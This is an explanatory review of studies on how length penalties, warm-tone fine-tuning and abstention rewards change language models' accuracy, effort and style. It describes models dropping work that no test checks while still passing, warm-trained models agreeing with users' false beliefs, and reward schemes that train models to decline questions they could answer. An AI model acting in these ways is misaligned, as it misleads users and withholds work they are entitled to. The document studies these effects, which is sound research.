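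FrogNano's results are favourable but less direct. Its developers added the penalty in the third round of training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the average attempt fell from 16,300 tokens after the second round to 13,200 after the third, while the solve rate rose by about 4 points. Each round also introduced new training tasks, which could account for either change. The penalty also did not keep attempts short permanently. By the end of the fifth round, with harder tasks and more room to work, they averaged 19,300 tokens.

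### When shorter answers were also better

In one experiment, even a penalty on every answer improved both accuracy and length. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, trained a model to say whether a short story contains a plot hole. Their method, LiteReason, lets the model replace some written reasoning with internal steps that it never puts into words. They added a length penalty both to ordinary training and to LiteReason:

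| Training | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Average length without penalty | Average length with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 91.9% | 114.5 tokens | 16.7 tokens |
| LiteReason | 87.4% | 93.6% | 34 tokens | 6 tokens |

The test had about 62 stories, so the gains are two stories in the first row and about four in the second. These gains are too small to show that the penalty raised accuracy, but the test would have revealed a large loss. In terms of the earlier example, the shortcut here seems to pass as often as the full solution, in which case a penalty can only help.

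It is less clear what the model learned. Its six-token responses have room for little more than the answer, yet the original model scored only 57% with 400 tokens of reasoning. The trained model may recognise plot holes without writing out its reasoning. It may also have found a cue in the wording, since other language models had inserted the errors into the stories. Gurung and colleagues expect a length penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing, where a yes or no isn't enough.

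Developers can also shorten answers without penalizing length, by choosing what the model learns from. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, compares pairs of models that answer questions about images. The models in each pair had the same design and training recipe, but one learned from a public dataset and the other from the company's selection of concise, correct examples. For the largest pair, with about 4 billion parameters, the selected data cut the average answer from 59.6 tokens to 32.5 and raised accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%. Answers were also shorter and more accurate with the selected data in both smaller pairs.

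DatologyAI checked whether its models gave shorter answers because they refused to answer, and found that refusals explained at most 1.8% of the differences in length between its models and others. The company also looked at image descriptions, where shortening could easily mean leaving things out. Training on the selected data made one model's descriptions 59% shorter, but they mentioned slightly more of the things they were supposed to mention.

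This is good evidence that a model can become briefer without doing less of the work. It doesn't show that brevity caused the higher accuracy, because the selection also removed bad examples. Part of the gap also comes from format errors, because the larger model trained on the public data mostly failed to give valid coordinates when asked to locate things in an image. Most of the tests also call for brief answers, which favors models trained on concise data. On mathematics, a model of about 2 billion parameters that wrote out its reasoning beat DatologyAI's model of the same size by 17 points. DatologyAI sells data selection, so it has an interest in the result.

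### Pressure for correct, dense answers can change style

Training for the work may also change the style, which would be the reverse of leakage. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that rewards for correct results, combined with pressure to use few tokens, make prose dense and hard to read.

The researchers first measured features that slow readers down, such as rare word combinations, strings of nouns, and verbs like "bites" with a lifeless subject. All nine recent models they tested used more rare word combinations and more of these verbs than human writers did. When software translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, most of these features became less common, which suggests that plainer wording was available. In one family of open models, the effects were larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model,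 and larger still in the reasoning model.

To test the cause, Clark and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each sentence had two correct forms, and one was usually shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that". Human writers use both forms, depending on the context. When training penalized length and did nothing to keep the model near its original style, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time, at every penalty strength tested. It also left out "that" in constructions it hadn't been trained on. The effect spread to only one of four unrelated kinds of construction, and only when nothing kept the model near its original style.

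The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar while its answers stay correct. It does not show that length penalties explain how large commercial models write, since outsiders don't know what rewards those models were trained with. *The Density of Thought* (2026) instead attributes a preference for dense text to the learning process itself. Clark and colleagues measured features of the text instead of testing readers, and they studied only English. The trend is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features.

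### What a passing test leaves out

Tests only discourage a model from dropping work that they check. Suppose 1,000 of the full solution's 4,000 tokens go on documentation and on an edge case, such as an empty file, that no test covers. Without them, the solution takes 3,000 tokens and still passes 90% of the time. If the length penalty applies to every token in a successful answer, any λ above zero gives the shorter version a higher average reward. If the first 4,000 tokens are exempt from the penalty, both versions get an average reward of 0.9, so the model has no incentive to drop the extra work or to keep it.

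Tests can miss many of a task's requirements. A model wrote FrogNano's training tasks and their tests, and only 28% to 38% of the requirements in the problem statements matched at least one test, depending on the round. A test may cover a requirement indirectly, so these figures probably understate the coverage. They still suggest that an agent could skip some of what the user asked for and get the full reward.

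A length penalty is less likely to train away checks that help a solution pass. The share of FrogNano's attempts that included some checking rose from 53% before training to 94% at the end, despite the length penalty in the last three rounds. Among attempts at the same task, successful ones were also 8 percentage points more likely than failed ones to run a test after the last edit. The penalty is most likely to remove checks that matter to the user but never affect the score, such as looking for a security problem that the task didn't mention.

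The developer can add edge-case tests that are hidden from the model, or require documentation for a solution to pass, but some useful work will remain that nobody thought to test. Pass rates could stay the same while models do less of that work. A developer who compares models trained with and without the penalty should therefore also count the edge cases that passing solutions handle, the functions they document, and the checks the models ran without being told to.

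## Training a warm or a cautious tone

Developers who want a friendly assistant often train a model on friendly replies. Models trained to sound warm have made more mistakes, although a sympathetic answer can be just as complete and correct as a blunt one. Researchers disagree about whether the tone causes the mistakes.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer tone and keep the meaning and facts exactly the same, then trained five models on the result: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

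They compared each model with its original version on 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions), and on 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The abstract gives rises of 10 to 30 points, more than the average rise on any of the four tests.

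The results changed when the researchers added a sentence to each question, such as one that expressed a feeling or a wrong guess at the answer ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London").

| User's message | Extra errors after warm training (points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
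| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not differ significantly from the question alone, so sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion.

The problem barely showed up on general benchmarks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only these tests would probably have released the warm models.

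The warm answers were 16% shorter, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. But this correction treats all text alike, and a reply with three sentences of sympathy has less room for the answer than a neutral reply of the same length. Missing content could therefore still explain some of the errors.

As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and the test condition. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons. The comparison is less even for GPT-4o because cold training was unstable and the researchers used a lower learning rate.

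Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt, with no training, had a weaker and less consistent effect, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

### The same conversations without the warmth

Training on old chat logs might make a model worse whatever their tone. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rebuilding the dataset from the same source and enlarging it to 15,870 conversations. The study then trained two versions of each of three 8-billion-parameter models, one on the original replies and the other on warm rewrites.

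Each cell in the table shows the scores, in percent, before training, after neutral training and after warm training, in that order.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 66 → 64 / 60 | 54 → 49 / 45 | 49 → 35 / 44 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 74 → 65 / 65 | 82 → 73 / 76 | 73 → 70 / 71 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 59 → 57 / 56 | 66 → 63 / 62 | 68 → 58 / 59 |
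| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 39 → 25 / 41 | 83 → 84 / 80 | 82 → 55 / 59 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 50 → 34 / 42 | 31 → 63 / 65 | 68 → 42 / 57 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 43 → 44 / 47 | 76 → 63 / 63 | 63 → 61 / 66 |

On the first three tests, neutral training lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points and warm training by 5.9. On the ten tests other than the one for empathy, the neutral model scored lower than the warm one in 16 of 30 comparisons, higher in 11, and the same in three. Retraining on these conversations can evidently lower scores this much without any change of tone.

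However, the overall result depends heavily on DeepSeek-R1. For the other two models, warm training lowered scores on the first three tests by 6.2 points and neutral training by 5.0, and each model lost 4 more points on trivia after warm training than after neutral training. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and training on ordinary chat may have disrupted the way it works through problems, which would explain its 27-point loss in mathematics after neutral training.

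Other results fit neither side's account. Qwen's honesty score doubled after both kinds of training. Llama's mathematics score fell by 14 points after neutral training and rose by 2 after warm training. But its starting score of 39% is suspiciously low, since Deng and colleagues measured 82% for the same model when it answered in ordinary text. Shi and colleagues asked for only a number in JSON, so these changes may partly reflect how much working each version wrote out.

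The reply also provides little evidence about agreement with false beliefs, which was half of the original finding. On Shi and colleagues' test of this tendency, the models resisted the user's opinion in only 4% to 6% of cases before any training, so warmth could hardly have lowered that rate.

### What each control rules out

The cold control shows that restyling these conversations doesn't always cause the errors, at least in the three larger models that Ibrahim and colleagues used for it. But a direct and concise style may itself improve accuracy, so the control isn't a neutral baseline. Cold training did improve Llama-70b, so part of the gap between the warm and cold versions may come from cold training helping.

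The neutral control shows that warmth doesn't account for the whole loss in a small model, but it can't show that warmth is harmless in a larger one. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, which would make damage from the conversations themselves more likely. Their neutral replies were the originals, while the warm ones had been rewritten, which could have improved or harmed them in ways unrelated to tone.

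The two results are therefore compatible. The cold control was run on models with 32 billion parameters or more, and the neutral control on models with 8 billion. In the original study, the only model to lose general knowledge after warm training also had 8 billion. Retraining itself may harm small models, while larger ones may be affected mainly by the warmth. Training the larger models on the original replies, with the original settings, would test this.

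The "warm" training replies may have differed from the originals in content as well as tone. The rewriting instructions asked for reassurance and for validation of the user's feelings, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies against the originals. If some rewrites softened corrections, the models learned to do the same from the content of their examples rather than from their tone.

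### Matching the tone to the subject

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, logic and law; firm for correcting users; professional for medicine and safety; and warm for emotional support. The scores below list the all-warm version first and the version with varied tone second.

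| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 66 → 66 / 67 | 54 → 51 / 57 | 49 → 49 / 45 |
| Misconceptions | 74 → 74 / 71 | 82 → 80 / 78 | 73 → 73 / 73 |
| Medical exams | 59 → 59 / 55 | 66 → 68 / 64 | 68 → 66 / 64 |
| School mathematics | 39 → 38 / 41 | 83 → 79 / 80 | 82 → 82 / 82 |
| Honesty under pressure | 50 → 27 / 42 | 31 → 22 / 51 | 68 → 55 / 62 |
| Short programs | 43 → 50 / 32 | 76 → 74 / 73 | 63 → 61 / 64 |

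Most of the earlier losses disappeared. On the first three tests, the average loss was 0.6 points with warmth throughout and 1.9 with tone by subject, so choosing the tone by subject can't explain why factual accuracy held up. The closer match between training and testing may explain it, since some of the examples came from the training portions of the same benchmarks and gave the models practice at the tests. The dataset was also less than a third as large, and less training usually changes a model less. These explanations are hard to separate without a neutral version of the dataset.

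Honesty under pressure is the exception. This test checks whether a model contradicts its own plain answer when a prompt pushes it to, for instance by requesting an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. Uniform warmth lowered the score for all three models, leaving them 7 to 29 points below the versions whose tone varied by subject. Both versions used the same requests, so this is some of the paper's best evidence that misplaced warmth does harm. However, the replies may have differed in more than tone, since a firm reply to a mistaken user is also more likely to contain a correction.

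Varying the tone by subject also lowered Llama's score on short programs, a subject missing from the dataset, by 11 points, and Qwen's rate of safe responses to harmful requests by 8 points.

A prompt can also make tone depend on the subject. With the original study's warm instructions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 84.6% in mathematics and from 73.2% to 62.0% on trivia. When the prompt asked for warmth only on emotional topics, accuracy was 90.4% in mathematics and 74.6% on trivia. But with this prompt GPT-4o-mini showed less empathy in counselling than with a plain prompt, apparently because it applied the line "Do not add unnecessary warmth" too widely.

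Rewarding empathy directly also lowered some other scores. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward based mainly on a judge's empathy ratings. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points and its mathematics score stayed the same. They did a single run and did not train a version on a neutral reward for comparison.

### Warm examples that don't give in

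Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that disagree warmly, as a skilled therapist might. Cheung and Yang tried something similar to improve safety in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (June 2026). They rewrote training conversations so that the users' messages were blunt and sceptical, and the replies were warm and calming without endorsing harmful ideas.

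They trained four small models this way and compared them with models trained on ordinary warm rewrites. The models trained on the new data gave fewer harmful answers to two sets of hostile prompts, and all four still sounded warmer than before training. Rewriting only the users' messages also made the models safer, but two of them became less warm. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the improvement over ordinary warm training was statistically significant for one model on the first set of prompts and two on the second.

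The scoring may overstate how well the method works. On the first set, software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and a model trained to sympathise might use such phrases while still giving harmful advice. Scores on MMLU fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points, but Cheung and Yang give no MMLU scores for ordinary warm training, so it isn't clear whether their method lowers scores more or less than ordinary warm training does. They did not test whether the models corrected factual mistakes or completed ordinary requests.

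### Hedging that informs and hedging that replaces the answer

A cautious tone raises a different problem, because a statement of uncertainty can be part of the work. Suppose a model converts the file of twelve functions and adds one of these remarks:

- "I couldn't test the date function, and it may mishandle leap years."
- "Results may vary, so consider consulting an experienced developer."

The first remark points the programmer to one function and one possible fault, while the second would fit any answer and gives the programmer nothing to check. If the model sends only the second remark and no code, it has given a warning instead of doing the work.

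"I don't know" can belong to either kind. It is useful when the model would otherwise have guessed wrong, but it counts as missing work when the model could have answered correctly. So whether training for caution causes leakage depends on which questions the model stops answering.

Most existing training favors confidence over caution. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer a confident one to a hedged one, and reward models inherit this preference. Length penalties may add to the effect, since one made a small model more confident as well as less accurate. Benchmarks also encourage guessing, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual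 questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered over three quarters of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it declined to answer when unsure.

### A scoring rule for uncertain answers

OpenAI researchers proposed a remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The test states a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

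expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score simplifies to 4p − 3. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points and should say "I don't know". (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that is a slip. The 2026 version gives 3.)

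Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to make models more careful. The model answers twice, and if the two answers disagree, it declines. Their results for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA imply these scores:

| | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71% | 28% | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| Two answers that must agree | 61% | 9% | 0.61 | 0.34 |

The careful version scores 10 points lower under ordinary scoring but clearly higher with the penalty. It gives up one correct answer for about every two errors it avoids. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an error harms the user.

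Stating the scoring in the question was not enough to make the models careful. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for declining to answer. Credit of 75% or 90% gives the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for an error. At both levels, without the double check, all four models still scored below zero on the penalty scale, which is worse than if they had never answered. Newer models have since replaced all four.

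The rule fits single questions better than long tasks. Suppose a model converts twelve functions and estimates a 95% chance that each of nine is correct and a 60% chance for each of the other three. If each correct function earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 3, the expected score is 5.4 points for submitting all twelve and 7.2 for submitting only the nine, so under the rule the model should leave three out. Many programmers would rather have a draft of those three with a warning, but the rule gives no credit for that.

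### Training a model into silence

Some developers use rules like this as a training reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a reward *r* for "I don't know". Answering gives a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. The last two columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know".

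| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence at which answering pays | Granite (2 billion parameters) | Qwen (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The top row makes sense, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. In the lower rows, Granite stopped answering questions it could have got right. Before training, it answered 45% correctly when it had the option to decline. After training with a reward of 0, it answered 15% correctly, and with a reward of 0.3 it answered none of the questions. The test had only about 100 questions, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

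Qwen's result at 0.3 is closer to a useful tradeoff. Its rates of correct and wrong answers were both 17 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. The score doesn't change if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, but if it subtracts three times as much, the score rises from −0.17 to 0.17.

One reason for the collapse is that group-based training compares a model's attempts at the same question with each other. When those attempts are a mix of wrong answers and "I don't know", declining is the best attempt in the group, so training reinforces it. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominate early in training and push models into an "abstention trap", often until they decline every question. When the reward counted only right and wrong answers, the models stopped declining altogether.

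Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may not recover. Suppose it is 90% likely to be right on half the questions and 30% likely on the rest, and an error costs 3 points:

- Answering everything earns −0.6 points per question.
- Declining everything earns 0.
- Answering only the easy half earns 0.3.

The third policy is best, but a model that doesn't yet separate easy questions from hard ones can raise its average reward by answering all questions less often. As it gets close to never answering, it produces too few answers to learn from. At a 1% chance of answering, the training signal is about 25 times weaker than at 50%. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens by the same factor, so it doesn't pull the model back. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.6 towards 0, which looks like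 progress on a chart.

The proof applies only to simplified models in which all questions share one limited signal of confidence, not to ordinary language models. In experiments, though, ten training steps were enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to stop answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a larger model later began answering again.

As a remedy, Che and colleagues have the model answer every question and report its confidence. Training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. In their tests, this improved accuracy and calibration, and the models answered more questions. Because the model still answers when it is unsure, a developer could also show a doubtful answer with a warning instead of hiding it.

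*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead bases the reward for declining on how hard the question is. It trains agents that search for information, and sets this reward at roughly 1 minus the model's estimated chance of solving the question. The agent therefore gets less reward for declining questions it can probably answer. The reward also drops when the agent declines too often overall.

### What a test of effort would add

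These studies mostly measure whether answers are correct, not how much work the model did. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from their error rates on three of their four tests, so declining more often would not have raised a warm model's error rate on those tests. Their questions were also short, so there was little for a model to leave out. Shi and colleagues' programming test comes closest to measuring finished work. On that test, all three models did at least as well after warm training on the chat logs as after neutral training. But the test uses short functions, so it could miss omissions that appear only in longer tasks.

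One of Shi and colleagues' results does suggest that a model left work undone. When they added an emotional sentence to medical questions, the accuracy of the original Llama-3.1-8B, before any warm training, fell from 43% to 29%, and to 17% when the sentence came after the question. Sometimes the model referred the user to crisis support without answering the question. After warm training on the task-matched data, the drop was only 4 points.

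To measure effort, a tester would give long tasks, each with a list of required parts, to the original model and to versions trained on neutral, warm and cold replies. The tester would send each task twice, once as a plain request and once as a request from a user who says they are exhausted. For the file of twelve functions, the tester would record how many functions each version converted, how many tests it ran and which obstacles it reported.

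For cautious training, the tester should collect the questions the new model declines and see how many the old one answers correctly. Counting the searches, tool calls and tokens before each "I don't know" would also show whether the model looked for an answer or gave up at once. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward, and the size of that reward controls how often it stops.

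Such a count is especially important if the training also penalises length. Kalai and colleagues describe two equivalent forms of the scoring rule. With *t* at 0.75, an error can lose 3 points and "I don't know" earn nothing, or an error can earn nothing and "I don't know" earn 0.75. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, and a check would make it 90% sure but add enough length to deduct 0.2 points. In the first form, checking earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should check. In the second, checking earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and "I don't know" earns 0.75, so it should stop. Differences between scores in the second form are a quarter as large, so the length penalty must also be divided by four to keep the incentive the same.
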